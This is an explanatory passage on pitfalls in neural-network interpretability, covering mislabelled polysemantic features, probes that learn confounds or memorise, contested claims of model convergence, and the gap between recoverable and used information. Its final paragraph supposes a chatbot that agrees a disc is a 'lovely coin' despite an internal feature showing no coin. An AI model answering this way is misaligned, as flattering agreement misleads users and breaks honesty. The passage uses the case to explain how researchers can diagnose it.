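Researchers can easily mislabel a feature because they often choose its label after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that single neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron responds to both coins and bicycles, a researcher who has only seen it respond to coins may think its response to a bicycle is a mistake.

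A probe can mislead in other ways. If every coin in its training images lay on a white cloth, the probe may have learned to detect the cloth. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the network. Harding describes a check by Hewitt and Liang in which researchers train a probe on inputs with random labels. A probe that learns these labels can memorise, so its success with the real labels may be weak evidence of how the network organises its information.

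Measures that compare whole networks can fail too. Landau and Keren discuss a 2024 paper in which Huh and colleagues found that larger models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, and suggested that the models were converging on the structure of reality. In 2026 Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When they controlled for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although some more local similarities remained. Landau and Keren add that even genuine similarity between models doesn't determine what their states represent. For example, two networks could agree perfectly because both respond to gold discs.

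Onoo and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference between information that researchers can recover and information that a network uses. They distorted the activations of several vision and language models, then searched for inputs that would produce similar activations. In the lower and middle layers of one vision model, VGG19, the recovered images still had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the originals when the correlation between the distorted and original activations had fallen to about 0.3. Much of the information therefore survived the distortion, but this doesn't show that the later layers could use it. A researcher might recover a clear picture of a disc from activations that the network can no longer classify.

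It can be hard to tell whether a network ignores an accurate feature or uses it badly. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a photograph of a disc and says, "What a lovely coin!" One of the chatbot's features correctly indicates that there is no coin, but if its training rewarded agreement, the chatbot may still answer that the coin is lovely. Researchers could remove the remark and ask whether there is a coin. If the chatbot now says "no", and changing the feature changes that answer, the chatbot can use the feature. Its earlier answer was then false because the later layers gave more weight to the user's remark than to the feature.
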